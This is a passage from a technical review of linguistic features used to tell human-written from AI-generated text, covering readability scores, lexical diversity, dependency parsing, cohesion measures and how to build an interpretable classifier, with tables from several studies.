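Georgiou (2024), in *Differentiating Between Human-Written and AI-Generated Texts Using Automatically Extracted Linguistic Features*, compared five essays by English teachers with five that GPT-4 wrote to the same length on the same questions. Average Reading Ease was 55.4 for the teachers and 28.4 for GPT-4. GPT-4's essays scored higher than the teachers' on Flesch-Kincaid grade (13.8 vs. 10.4), fog (16.4 vs. 12.5), SMOG (15.7 vs. 12.5) and Coleman-Liau (17.3 vs. 11.7).

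All five formulas rate GPT-4's text as harder to read than the teachers', but because they measure similar things, they provide little more evidence than one formula would. The two Flesch formulas both use words per sentence and syllables per word, so these averages can be calculated from the average scores. The teachers averaged about 19 words per sentence and 1.56 syllables per word, and GPT-4 about 18 and 1.89. GPT-4's sentences were no longer than the teachers', so its longer words account for the whole gap in Flesch scores. GPT-4 also used a larger share of content words. But Georgiou's prompts asked for a "formal academic register" and the style of a high-scoring exam essay, which may have produced much of the difference.

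Pudasaini and colleagues' averages cover far more text, from PAN, COLING and the smaller Ghostbuster benchmark of student essays, creative writing and news. Each value in the characters-per-word row is their average character count, including spaces, divided by their average word count.

| Average per text | PAN, human | PAN, machine | COLING, human | COLING, machine | Ghostbuster, human | Ghostbuster, machine |
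|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease | 64.3 | 43.3 | 78.2 | 72.1 | 82.1 | 69.8 |
| Characters per word | 5.7 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| TTR | 0.555 | 0.590 | 0.626 | 0.608 | 0.494 | 0.494 |
| Hapax ratio | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.477 | 0.461 | 0.353 | 0.355 |
| Word entropy | 5.05 | 5.03 | 5.90 | 5.95 | 6.75 | 6.76 |
| Repeated word pairs, share of all pairs | 0.049 | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.056 | 0.064 |
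| Compression ratio | 0.489 | 0.482 | 0.591 | 0.542 | 0.485 | 0.463 |

Machine text has lower Reading Ease scores and longer words than human text in all three corpora. The Reading Ease gap ranges from 21 points in PAN, where much of the human text is fiction, to 6 in COLING, so a cut-off chosen on PAN would work poorly on COLING.

From human to machine text, TTR rises in PAN, falls in COLING and doesn't change in Ghostbuster. The machine texts are shorter in all three, which should raise their TTR even if their vocabulary is no richer. With the same β of 0.75 as before, the difference in length alone would give machine TTRs of about 0.58 in PAN, 0.64 in COLING and 0.52 in Ghostbuster. The actual values are 0.59, 0.61 and 0.49. This rough adjustment to averages suggests that length explains most of the rise in PAN, and that machine vocabulary in the other two corpora is slightly less varied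 than its TTR implies.

Entropy and the hapax ratio should be compared only within a corpus, because Pudasaini and colleagues seem to have calculated them differently across corpora. COLING's human texts average 109 distinct words, so their average entropy can be at most 6.8 bits, or 4.7 with natural logarithms, and the reported 5.90 must be in bits. PAN's texts have over three times as many distinct words but a lower reported entropy, which makes sense if that figure uses natural logarithms. The hapax ratios for COLING and Ghostbuster appear to be divided by the total number of words, although the definition uses the number of distinct words.

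The last two rows are more consistent. Machine texts repeat more word pairs and compress further in all three corpora, although shorter texts normally compress less. Repeated phrases may therefore be a steadier sign of machine text than a small vocabulary.

### A study of 360 essays

Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, made the most detailed comparison of vocabulary. They recruited 240 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Half spoke English as a first language and half as a second. Each half had 30 people at each of four education levels, from high school to doctorate. Everyone wrote at least 250 words in answer to an old exam question on whether broad knowledge is better than specialisation. Four ChatGPT models answered the same question 30 times each.

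Kendro and colleagues reduced words to their lemmas and computed six measures. Volume is the number of words, and abundance is the number of different words. MATTR is the proportion of different words in a 50-word window, averaged as the window moves through the text. Evenness is how equally the text uses its different words. Disparity is the average number of words that share a meaning, according to the dictionary database WordNet. Dispersion counts how often a word recurs within 20 words of its previous use, so a low score means repetitions are far apart.

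The human row in the table below is the average of the eight groups. MATTR is given as the number of different words per 50 words, and TTR is average abundance divided by average volume.

| Writer | Words | Different words | TTR | MATTR | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 273 | 131 | 0.48 | 38.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 468 | 213 | 0.46 | 41.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4 | 543 | 263 | 0.49 | 41.5 | 8.2 |
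| GPT-4.5 | 350 | 207 | 0.59 | 44.2 | 5.8 |
| o4-mini | 501 | 313 | 0.63 | 45.0 | 4.8 |

The LLM essays as a group were more diverse than the human essays on all six measures. GPT-3.5's essays had a lower TTR than the human essays because they were much longer, but their MATTR was higher. A researcher who used only TTR would have concluded that GPT-3.5 has a poorer vocabulary than these writers.

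Kendro and colleagues then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. They left out volume and abundance so that it could not rely on essay length. With the remaining four measures, it classified 70 of 72 test essays correctly (97.2%), missing one machine text and wrongly flagging one human text. To rank the measures, they recorded how much performance fell without each one. Dispersion mattered most (0.344), followed by MATTR (0.205), disparity (0.117) and evenness (0.094).

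That is a strong result for four numbers, but the test was easy. Every essay answered the same question, so the classifier was not tested on new topics or genres. The machine essays also varied less than the human ones, with a standard deviation of MATTR between 0.57 and 0.81 within each model and between 1.57 and 2.09 within each human group. The classifier mislabeled one of the 46 human essays, which is compatible with an underlying false positive rate of up to about 11%. Kendro and colleagues point out that the participants received a flat fee and may have hurried. More careful writers might have scored closer to the models.

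The newer models were further from human writing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not differ significantly on any of the four measures the classifier used, while GPT-4.5 and o4-mini had higher MATTR and evenness and lower dispersion. A second classifier identified the correct model for 15 of 24 test essays, compared with an expected six by guessing.

The same measures did not separate groups of people. A classifier for first-language and second-language writers was right 44.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and one for education level was right 25.9% of the time, compared with 25%. This is weak evidence that a vocabulary-based detector would not treat second-language writers differently, since it comes from one question and from people fluent enough to take paid studies in English. A detector will tend to wrongly flag people with small vocabularies if machine text has a less varied vocabulary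 than human text, and people with large vocabularies if it has a more varied one.

### Has the direction changed?

Most earlier research found less lexical diversity in machine text than in human writing, the opposite of what Kendro and colleagues found. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) surveys 44 articles and reports this result for nearly all those that measured lexical diversity. Only two found more diversity in machine text, and one of these, by Zindela, still found less variety among function words.

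The articles also report that LLMs used "can", "and", "by" and "with" more often than human writers did, as well as vague references to people such as "others" and "researchers". LLMs used fewer idioms and less often used "but", "because", "although", "I", "my" and verbs such as "say" and "hate". One study found that LLMs used longer words, but another found no notable difference in word length.

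The survey mostly covers older models. Of its 44 articles, 25 (57%) included GPT-3.5, 40 included English, and only 15 used models from more than one family. Only nine used more than one prompt, and none of those compared the language that different prompts produced. One of the articles, by Herbold and colleagues, compared models and found that student essays were more diverse than GPT-3.5's but less diverse than GPT-4's.

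Newer evidence mostly points to higher diversity in machine text. In *SlopBench* (2026), model texts had a higher average MTLD than the matching human texts in all 72 combinations of model and domain. Some of the human texts were very short, so the best comparison is email, where lengths were similar. Human emails averaged 101.5, while the model averages ranged from 107.3 (GPT-5.4 Mini) to 149.8 (Grok 4.5). In *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026), essays that English learners wrote with newer LLMs also had higher MTLD than those written with earlier ones, especially among the stronger students. But those essays mix human and machine writing.

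The narrower range of word classes that Gude and colleagues found in newer models is compatible with a rise in MTLD, because a model can vary its nouns and adjectives while using fewer grammatical classes. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) used MATTR with a 100-word window on English and Czech texts, and found several Anthropic models close to human values at two sampling temperatures. Sampling temperature controls how readily a model picks less likely words, and raising it gave equal or greater diversity in every case except DeepSeek's in Czech.

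The difference in lexical diversity between human and machine writing has probably reversed, at least within a single English text. Some of the older findings may also have come from applying raw TTR to longer machine texts, as with the GPT-3.5 essays. A detector trained on GPT-3.5 to treat low diversity as a sign of machine writing could now classify newer machine text as human.

Text with varied vocabulary can still repeat phrases. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that, after the same three words, LLMs use fewer different fourth words than people do. The phrase "one of the most" occurs 2,787 times in its larger LLM corpus and 870 times in the human one. In *SlopBench*, Mistral Large ranked in the middle for vocabulary but scored 91.2 for repeated openings. This fits the repeated word pairs in Pudasaini and colleagues' corpora. A builder should therefore measure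 the variety of words and of phrases separately.

### What changes in Hindi

In Hindi, the readability result reverses. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (Agrahari, Kumar and Singh, 2026) compared human texts from news, Wikipedia, essays and question answering with texts from eight LLMs. The human texts scored as the hardest to read, with a Reading Ease of 53.2, while the models' scores ranged from 58.4 to 80.3.

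Agrahari and colleagues warn that Flesch's constants come from English, and they treat the score as exploratory. The syllable counts also look unreliable. Mistral's Hindi texts had the longest sentences, at 40 words, and the highest fog index, at 16.7, yet they had the second-highest Reading Ease because the software counted only 1.02 syllables per word, against 1.50 in human text. A Hindi text made almost entirely of one-syllable words is implausible, so the counter probably failed. LFTK treats the Flesch-Kincaid grade as English-only because its syllable counter works only for English. Anyone building a detector for another language needs a syllable counter made for that language and a sentence splitter that recognises its punctuation, such as the vertical bar that ends a Hindi sentence.

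The length problem is extreme in the vocabulary comparison. Human texts averaged only 29 words, while the models' averages ranged from 115 to 773. Human texts had a TTR of 0.84, and machine texts 0.40 to 0.60. With a β of 0.75, a TTR of 0.84 at 29 words would fall to 0.58 at 127 words, the average length of the GPT texts, whose actual TTR was 0.60. Length could therefore explain the whole gap between the human and GPT texts. MATTR could not show whether it does, because the average human text is shorter than a single 50-word window.

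## Measuring sentence structure and cohesion

Readability formulas ignore word order. Measuring grammar requires software that works out how the words in each sentence relate to one another, and its mistakes carry over into the features. Measures of cohesion, the visible links between sentences, are also affected by software errors, and there is much less evidence on these measures in machine-generated text.

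### Parsing one sentence

A tagger is a program that labels each word with its part of speech, using the surrounding words to settle doubtful cases. For example, "position" is usually a noun, but it is a verb in the formal bicycle passage's instruction to "position the chain". That passage ends with the sentence "Regular maintenance considerably reduces the likelihood of similar problems recurring."

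A dependency parser then attaches every word except one to another word, its head, and names the link, which is called a dependency relation. The word without a head is the root, normally the main verb. The abbreviations below are labels from spaCy, a free Python library that Pudasaini and colleagues, among many others, use for parsing.

| Word | Part of speech | Head | Relation | Distance to head |
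|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | adjective | maintenance | adjectival modifier (amod) | 1 |
| maintenance | noun | reduces | subject (nsubj) | 2 |
| considerably | adverb | reduces | adverbial modifier (advmod) | 1 |
| reduces | verb | none | root | none |
| the | determiner | likelihood | determiner (det) | 1 |
| likelihood | noun | reduces | direct object (dobj) | 2 |
| of | preposition | likelihood | prepositional modifier (prep) | 1 |
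| similar | adjective | problems | adjectival modifier (amod) | 1 |
| problems | noun | recurring | subject (nsubj) | 1 |
| recurring | verb | of | clause after a preposition (pcomp) | 3 |

Most grammatical features can be calculated from a table like this. Three of the ten words are nouns, so the share of nouns is 0.30. The nine distances add up to 13, so the average dependency distance is 1.44. Tree depth is the number of links in the longest chain up to the root. Here the chain runs from "similar" through "problems", "recurring", "of" and "likelihood" to "reduces", so the depth is five. Long distances and deep trees suggest complex syntax. The sentence also has two clauses, because "similar problems recurring" has its own subject and verb inside the main clause.

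These values depend on the labelling convention as well as on the sentence. Universal Dependencies, a widely used alternative, would attach "of" to "recurring" and "recurring" to "likelihood", which would raise the average distance to 1.78 and lower the depth to four.

### How parser errors enter the features

A parser could easily misread the end of this sentence. The writer means that problems are less likely to recur, but "problems recurring" can also mean "problems that recur". On that reading, "problems" attaches to "of", and "recurring" attaches to "problems" as its description. This lowers the depth from five to four and the average distance from 1.44 to 1.33. The clause count may change too, since a program that finds clauses by their labels might count a clause that describes a noun but not one labelled pcomp.

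Parsing errors that are equally common in human and machine texts only add noise. A parser that makes more errors on one class is a bigger problem, because a classifier can use the errors to tell the classes apart. Ahmed and Hammond (2026) warn in *Dependency AI* that parsing may get worse on noisy or informal text, which is probably more common in human writing.

Reinhart and colleagues had this problem with their main source, the Corpus of Contemporary American English. For copyright reasons, its distributors delete ten words in every 200, and the broken sentences can mislead a parser. The researchers therefore built a second corpus from unbroken texts, but some of its television and film scripts came from scanned pages. Any scanning errors would affect the human continuations more than the machine ones. A builder can check for such a difference by parsing 50 sentences from each class,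 correcting the parses by hand and comparing the error rates.

### Variation in sentence length

Measuring the spread of sentence lengths doesn't require a parser, only a program that splits text into sentences. The usual measure is the standard deviation. In the plain bicycle passage, the sentences have 5, 15, 7, 13, 5 and 5 words, for a standard deviation of 4.1. In the formal passage, they have 15, 6, 19 and 10 words, for a standard deviation of 4.9. But the formal sentences are longer on average, and longer sentences have more room to vary. Dividing the standard deviation by the average length gives 0.49 for the plain passage and 0.39 for the formal one, so the plain passage varies more relative to its average sentence length.

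Pudasaini and colleagues' averages for grammatical features cover the same three corpora as their vocabulary measures:

| Average per text | PAN, human | PAN, machine | COLING, human | COLING, machine | Ghostbuster, human | Ghostbuster, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of sentence length, in words | 14.7 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| Longest minus shortest sentence, in words | 57.2 | 35.1 | 30.5 | 25.4 | 31.0 | 25.1 |
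| Clauses per sentence | 3.14 | 2.81 | 1.27 | 1.04 | 1.35 | 1.13 |
| "Sentence complexity" | 21.5 | 19.9 | 20.1 | 21.0 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Different sequences of four part-of-speech tags | 519 | 387 | 188 | 173 | 394 | 328 |
| Nouns and numerals, share of words | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.257 | 0.263 | 0.232 | 0.261 |

Sentence length varies less in machine text than in human text in all three corpora, by 42% in PAN, 11% in COLING and 19% in Ghostbuster. Two of the articles in Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey report the same pattern, making it one of the steadier differences between human and machine writing. PAN probably exaggerates the difference because much of its human text is fiction, which mixes one-word lines of dialogue with long descriptions. In COLING the gap is only one word, and averages don't show how much individual texts overlap. The feature is also useless for very short texts, since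 a text with one sentence has a spread of zero and therefore looks extremely machine-like whoever wrote it.

The "sentence complexity" row seems to be mislabeled and to give the average number of words per sentence, although Pudasaini and colleagues define it as average dependency depth. An average depth of 20 is not realistic for English prose, because a sentence of n words has a depth of at most n − 1, and reaches it only if each word depends on the next in a single chain. If the values are sentence lengths, the standard deviation divided by the average falls from human to machine text in all three datasets, from 0.68 to 0.43 in PAN, from 0.44 to 0.38 in COLING and from 0.44 to 0.36 in Ghostbuster, so shorter machine sentences do not explain the lower spread.

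Machine text also has fewer clauses per sentence than human text in every corpus. PAN's human texts average more than twice as many clauses per sentence as the other two sets of human texts. This may reflect a different way of counting, so the feature is safer to compare within a corpus than across corpora.

The count of tag sequences mostly reflects text length. Dividing it by the number of words gives 0.75 for human and 0.67 for machine texts in PAN, 0.72 and 0.73 in COLING, and 0.67 and 0.69 in Ghostbuster. Shorter texts normally score slightly higher on this ratio, for the same reason that they have a higher TTR. Only PAN therefore offers evidence that machine text uses a narrower range of grammatical patterns.

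### Biber's features and register

A parser can produce hundreds of counts, so anyone building a detector has to choose among them. Many researchers use the 67 features from Biber's 1988 study, which include first-person pronouns, contractions, passives, several types of subordinate clause and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development"). Programs usually report each feature as a rate per 1,000 words.

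The features are useful mainly because they occur together. People in conversation address each other directly and have no time to plan, so they use "I" and "you", contractions and loosely joined clauses. Writers of research articles can revise and have a lot of information to fit in, so they use long words and many nouns and prepositions. A group of features that rise and fall together is a much better guide to the register than any single feature, since a news report, a manual and an encyclopedia entry may all lack first-person pronouns.

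Biber's dimensions are six such groups, which he found in texts from 23 registers and named after what the features do. One runs from involved to informational language, and another separates narrative from non-narrative text. Nieth and colleagues describe a text's score on a dimension as a weighted sum:

Dimension score = Σ w_f × z_f

w_f is the published weight of feature f, and z_f is the feature's rate in the text minus its average rate, divided by its standard deviation. The plain bicycle passage has five first-person pronouns in 50 words, or 100 per 1,000, and the formal one has none. These pronouns move the plain passage's score towards the involved end of the first dimension.

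Rates from a passage that short are unreliable. Biber's rule counts words ending in -tion, -ment, -ness and -ity as nominalisations, so it includes "adjustment" in the formal passage but misses "maintenance". "Adjustment" alone gives the passage a rate of 20 per 1,000, and without it the rate would be zero. According to Nieth and colleagues, the features become stable from 400 tokens.

A detector can mistake human writing in a formal register for machine-generated text, since both have many nouns and few pronouns. But LLM text can also be recognizable because its features don't suit the situation, such as dense noun phrases in a chat. Nieth and colleagues tested for such mismatches with seven instruction-tuned models in five registers: conversation, research papers, online instructions, fiction and news. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two sets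 of texts across all 67 features and is zero only if both sets come from the same distribution. For comparison, they repeatedly measured the distance between two random samples of human texts.

The models differed from human writers in every setup. The closest model varied by register, and larger models had no consistent advantage. Nieth and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that sampling settings, which affect vocabulary, have no systematic effect on Biber's dimensions. If so, raising the temperature would do little to hide a grammatical pattern.

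### Grammar in matched continuations

Reinhart and colleagues provide the best-controlled evidence on grammar, because each model continued the same passage as the human author. Any differences therefore persisted even though the models had a long example of the author's style. After removing failed outputs, they had 8,290 passages, each with a human continuation and six machine ones. The passages came from academic articles, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs and scripts.

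The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at two to five times the human rate, and nominalisations at 1.5 to 2 times. One Llama 3 sentence about environmental schemes has four nominalisations: "deforestation", "destruction", "pollution" and "consumption". The models also joined phrases with "and" and used clauses beginning with "that" as sentence subjects more often than people did. GPT-4o used the agentless passive ("the model was fitted") about half as often as people did, although its style is otherwise close to academic prose.

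Some habits were specific to one model family. GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o Mini, used downtoners such as "barely" and "nearly" more than people did, and joined clauses with "and" less often. Meta's Llama models did the reverse, so a detector that relies on downtoners could do well on OpenAI's models and fail on Meta's. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, identified the source of a continuation correctly 66% of the time when choosing among human authors and six models, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its errors confused two sizes of the same kind of model, so size seems to affect grammatical style less than training does.

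These models date from 2024, but newer results are similar. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) compares statistics reports by students from before LLMs with expert writing and LLM output. It uses linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sums of features that best separate known groups. Students used more first-person pronouns, contractions and particles such as "well" and "anyway". The LLM texts had more present participles and nominalisations than both the student reports and the expert writing, so imitation of professional prose does not fully explain how often LLMs use these constructions.

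### Classifying by relation labels alone

Ahmed and Hammond tested how well a detector can work from grammar alone. Their detector, DependencyAI, parses a text with spaCy and keeps only the dependency relation labels, in order. "Regular maintenance considerably reduces" and "Hungry dogs often chase" both become "amod nsubj advmod ROOT". The detector therefore can't use vocabulary to identify a text's topic, which removes one of the most common confounds.

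It then counts single labels and pairs of neighbouring labels. TF-IDF weighting raises the values of items that are frequent in a text and lowers those of items that occur in most texts. The weighted counts go into LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the previous ones.

When trained and tested on the same language, this approach distinguished human from machine texts with an accuracy of 98.0% in English, 97.9% in German, 99.5% in Russian, 96.9% in Italian and 92.7% in Chinese. Adding pairs of labels to single labels raised accuracy in Chinese by about five points, while adding sequences of three made little difference in any language. In a harder English task, the detector had to identify a text as human or as the output of one of six models. It was right 88.9% of the time when the training data covered all the domains.

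Accuracy dropped sharply on domains left out of training, to 61.2% on peer reviews, 60.9% on Reddit answers, 59.1% on student essays, 44.3% on WikiHow, 34.3% on Wikipedia and 28.5% on scientific abstracts. For the abstracts, 86.7% of the errors were texts attributed to the model Dolly-v2. For WikiHow, 66.2% of the errors were texts from one of the six models labelled as human. Although its input contained no words, the detector had evidently learned patterns that were partly specific to registers.

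In English, the detector's most useful label was "dep", which spaCy assigns when it cannot identify a grammatical relation, and three of the next strongest features were pairs containing it. Ahmed and Hammond say that unusual constructions or the parser's limits could produce this label. Headings, list fragments and stray symbols could produce it too, so some of the detector's 98% score may come from layout or broken text. A user who asks why the detector flagged an essay would learn only that the essay contains many unidentified relations. The position of the subject, the next most important cue, is easier to explain.

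### Where studies of grammar disagree

Of the 44 articles in Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey, 40 examine grammar. Several find more nouns, determiners, prepositions and coordinating conjunctions in machine text, and fewer adverbs. This fits the higher rate of nominalisation, since determiners and prepositions mostly accompany nouns. The share of nouns and numerals is also higher in machine text in all three of Pudasaini and colleagues' corpora, though in COLING the difference is only 0.263 against 0.257. One article in the survey found no differences in part-of-speech patterns.

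Four articles conclude that machine text is syntactically more complex, mostly based on dependency distances, and a fifth reports a difference without giving its direction. This seems to conflict with Pudasaini and colleagues' corpora, where machine text has fewer clauses per sentence. Both results could be right, because long noun phrases increase dependency distances without adding clauses. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) cites an earlier finding that human news has shorter constituents (the word groups that make up a sentence) and more efficient dependency distances, which also suggests that machine text has longer phrases. Average sentence length supports neither result, because the articles disagree on whether LLMs write longer sentences than people.

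Findings on adjectives conflict more clearly. The survey concludes that machine text has fewer adjectives, but in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays by LLMs had 33% more adjectives than essays by people, along with 14% more nouns and 50% fewer pronouns. LLMs instructed to make minimal edits to existing text still increased adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. People revising essays usually changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

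Georgiou also found more adjectival modifiers, nouns and coordination in GPT-4's essays, and fewer pronouns and auxiliary verbs. But he had only five essays per group, so the smallest p-value his test can produce is about 0.008. No result could remain significant after a strict correction for more than six comparisons, and his software extracted 94 measures. His findings are mainly a small addition to the larger studies.

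Results for proper nouns and commas also differ between studies. Studies in the survey found fewer of both in machine text, while *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) finds more of both in scientific text that LLMs had modified. Human scientific texts had more brackets, conjunctions and compounds. Punctuation and relations such as adverbial clauses had a major influence on both of the paper's classifiers. These results don't necessarily conflict, because revising a scientist's draft is a different task from writing a news story from a headline. But builders should measure such features on the kind of text their detector will be used on.

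Results can also reverse between registers. Terčon and Dobrovoljc describe a study by Sardinha in which machine-generated academic texts contained more persuasive language than human ones, while machine-generated essays and conversations contained less. Across most of this evidence, more nouns and fewer pronouns are more dependable signs of machine-generated text than adjectives, commas or complexity.

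### Links between sentences

All the features so far could be computed one sentence at a time and then combined. Cohesion concerns the links between sentences or paragraphs. *Writing creativity, cohesion, and formal linguistic competence in LLMs* lists connecting words, repetition and references as the usual signs of cohesion.

The easiest measure is the number of connectives divided by the number of words. *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (2025) counts several types in research abstracts, including basic connectives ("for", "and", "nor"), connectives of reason ("therefore") and connectives of order ("to begin with"). Those three basic words appear a total of three times in each bicycle passage, but one in the formal passage is a preposition ("for many reasons"), and none of the six joins one sentence to the next. *Model interpretability enhances domain generalization in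 the case of textual complexity modeling* counts causal and non-causal connectives separately, and notes that detecting them takes sophisticated software because they vary so much.

Word overlap measures how much vocabulary nearby sentences share. Noun overlap requires the same noun, argument overlap also accepts matching pronouns, and stem overlap accepts related forms such as "repair" and "repairing". In the plain passage, only one of the five pairs of neighbouring sentences shares a content word, "come", and its two uses ("had come off" and "came out") are unrelated.

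Neighbouring sentences in the formal passage share no content words at all. Its first and third sentences both mention the bicycle and the chain, but a measure limited to neighbours misses this. The same study of textual complexity looks further back, at up to four preceding sentences:

Cohesion over n sentences = 1/(N − 1) × Σ_i Σ_j sim(s_i, s_{i−j}), for j from 1 to n

N is the number of sentences, and sim is the similarity of two sentences. If sim counts shared content words, the formal passage scores 0 with n = 1 and 2/3 with n = 2.

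Counting shared referents, the people and things that sentences refer to, gives a different score. In "Replacing it is a straightforward procedure", "it" refers to the chain, which links that sentence to those before and after it, so the score with n = 1 becomes 2/3. To find this link, a program has to work out what each pronoun refers to, which is called coreference resolution. In the plain passage, it would have to match "her" with a neighbour mentioned two sentences earlier. Its mistakes would affect the cohesion score just as parser errors affect tree depth.

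Similarity can also be the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For paragraphs, Pudasaini and colleagues use a vector with one TF-IDF weight per word and compute

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

If two paragraphs each contain four distinct words of equal weight and share one of them, their similarity is 1 / (2 × 2) = 0.25. Paragraphs with the same words in the same proportions score 1, and paragraphs with no shared words score 0. Latent semantic analysis replaces these word counts with shorter vectors learned from the contexts in which words occur, so "bicycle" and "pedal" can count as related. But a reader can then no longer check the score by finding the repeated words.

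### Coh-Metrix and TAACO

Two programs compute most of these measures. Coh-Metrix calculates more than 200 measures of cohesion, language and readability. Researchers often use its summary scores, two of which concern cohesion. Referential cohesion reflects overlap in words and ideas, and deep cohesion reflects causal and intentional connectives such as "because" and "so that".

SoLET Lab's *TAACO* (Tool for the Automatic Analysis of Text Cohesion) separates local cohesion between sentences from global cohesion between larger units, usually paragraphs. A third group, overall cohesion, covers properties of the whole text such as lexical diversity, so a "cohesion" score may partly repeat the vocabulary measures already in a detector. TAACO reduces words to lemmas before comparing them and uses the WordNet dictionary to match synonyms.

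### Cohesion and coherence

Cohesion is a property of the text, while coherence is the sense a reader makes of it. The bicycle passages are easy to follow because readers know what a chain does, even though neighbouring sentences share almost no words. A text can also be cohesive without being coherent: "The bike has a chain. The chain has links. Links between countries encourage trade." Each sentence after the first repeats a word from the one before, but the sentences make no overall point.

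Readers don't always rate essays with more cohesive devices as more cohesive. *Enhancing Essay Cohesion Assessment* (2025) describes a study in which people gave lower cohesion ratings to essays with more connectives, more pronoun reference and more overlap. In other research it cites, overlap between neighbouring paragraphs went with higher ratings, but repetition of verbs between sentences went with lower ones. One explanation is that weak writers repeat themselves and add connectives where the logic is already obvious. A high connective count is therefore not evidence that an essay's argument is well or badly organised.

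### The evidence on cohesion in machine text

The oldest direct comparison using Coh-Metrix is a small study, *Chinese Intermediate English Learners outdid ChatGPT in deep cohesion* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023). It compared 40 stories about a personal experience by Chinese university students of English with 40 generated by the original ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT's average Coh-Metrix percentile was 73 for referential cohesion, against the students' 47, but only 55 for deep cohesion, against their 71. ChatGPT repeated words and ideas more and used fewer connectives of cause and purpose.

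If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these gaps correspond to an AUROC of about 0.82 for referential cohesion and 0.71 for deep cohesion, so either measure alone would misclassify many texts. Zhou and colleagues then told ChatGPT to revise its stories, focusing on the components where it had differed. Referential cohesion fell by 11 points, while deep cohesion rose by only 4, which was not statistically significant.

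This result is hard to generalise to other writers and models. The students were learners, who may use "because" and "so" more than experienced writers do, and everyone wrote on one topic. Georgiou's summary of later research describes the reverse pattern, with machine text containing obvious conjunctions but less tracking of what it refers to. Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey also has mixed findings, with two articles reporting fewer or more repetitive discourse markers in machine text and another reporting heavy use of cohesive devices.

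Pudasaini and colleagues' averages come from far more text but do not settle the question. The per-1,000-word rows and the words-per-paragraph row below are ratios of those averages.

| Average | PAN, human | PAN, machine | COLING, human | COLING, machine | Ghostbuster, human | Ghostbuster, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse markers per text | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 2.13 | 1.38 |
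| Discourse markers per 1,000 words | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.47 | 2.32 | 3.62 | 2.89 |
| Transition phrases per text | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 1.47 | 1.46 |
| Transition phrases per 1,000 words | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 3.07 |
| Similarity of adjacent paragraphs | 0.198 | 0.247 | 0.052 | 0.077 | 0.222 | 0.210 |
| Words per paragraph | 26 | 32 | 37 | 63 | 47 | 52 |

Discourse markers are less common in machine text in PAN and Ghostbuster and more common in COLING. Adjusting for length does not change the direction of these differences, but it nearly eliminates the one in PAN. Transition phrases, which come from a separate word list, are more common per word in machine text in all three corpora, so in PAN and Ghostbuster the direction of the difference depends on which list is used. Both lists must also be short, since a 695-word text in PAN contains less than one discourse marker on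 average. Most texts probably contain none, so counting them gives a classifier little information.

Paragraph similarity is higher in machine text than in human text in PAN and COLING, and slightly lower in Ghostbuster. Layout could partly explain the higher scores, because machine paragraphs are longer than human ones in all three corpora, especially COLING, and longer paragraphs have more chances to share words. A text with only one paragraph has nothing to compare it with, so its score depends on how the program handles missing values. If the program records zero, these texts will look incoherent.

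Genre also affects word overlap. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva et al., 2025) applies TAACO to texts from COLING and associates scientific prose with high overlap and repetition, because it reuses the same technical terms. A detector that treats overlap as a sign of machine authorship could therefore wrongly flag scientists' writing because its terminology is consistent.

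Few detectors test cohesion properly. Xia and colleagues group their features into vocabulary, sentiment, readability, parts of speech and grammar, and El Attar and colleagues' large ranking study has no cohesion measures. *A Lightweight Approach to Detection of AI-Generated Texts Using Stylometric Features* (2025) does include them, with counts of connectives and chains of references among its 68 features. It uses 10,000 human and 10,000 machine essays from a public dataset. But a classifier that combines cohesion with readability and other features can do well even if cohesion contributes nothing. Training the same classifier with and without the cohesion features, on texts matched for length and paragraph layout, would show whether they help.

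## Fitting a classifier whose decisions can be read

A weighted sum is the simplest way to turn a text's measurements into a single score, and it lets a reader see how much each feature contributed. More flexible classifiers can find patterns that a weighted sum misses, but their decisions are harder to follow.

### Preparing the measurements

Most counts first have to become rates, so that the classifier doesn't just measure text length. El Attar and colleagues divide all their counts by the number of tokens, except direct measures of length such as the number of sentences. They also remove any feature that has the same value in every text.

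Some values will be missing, such as the paragraph similarity of a text with only one paragraph. El Attar and colleagues fill these gaps with the most common value for yes/no features, the median for whole numbers and skewed measurements, and the mean for roughly normal ones. A builder can also add a yes/no feature that marks where a value was missing, so that the effect of the gap on the score is visible.

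The next step is to standardise each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This puts sentence lengths and noun shares on the same scale and makes their weights comparable. The averages and standard deviations should come from the training texts and stay fixed. If a teacher's software standardised 30 essays by their own average instead, each student's score would depend on the rest of the class, and the essays would look ordinary even if a chatbot had written all of them.

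One of El Attar and colleagues' features has a similar problem. For each text, it counts the words that occur only once in the whole training set or, for test texts, the whole test set. The training set has about 343,000 texts and the test set about 60,000, so a word has fewer chances to recur in the test set. An essay from outside the study belongs to neither set, so a practical version would look up each word in a fixed list made from the training texts.

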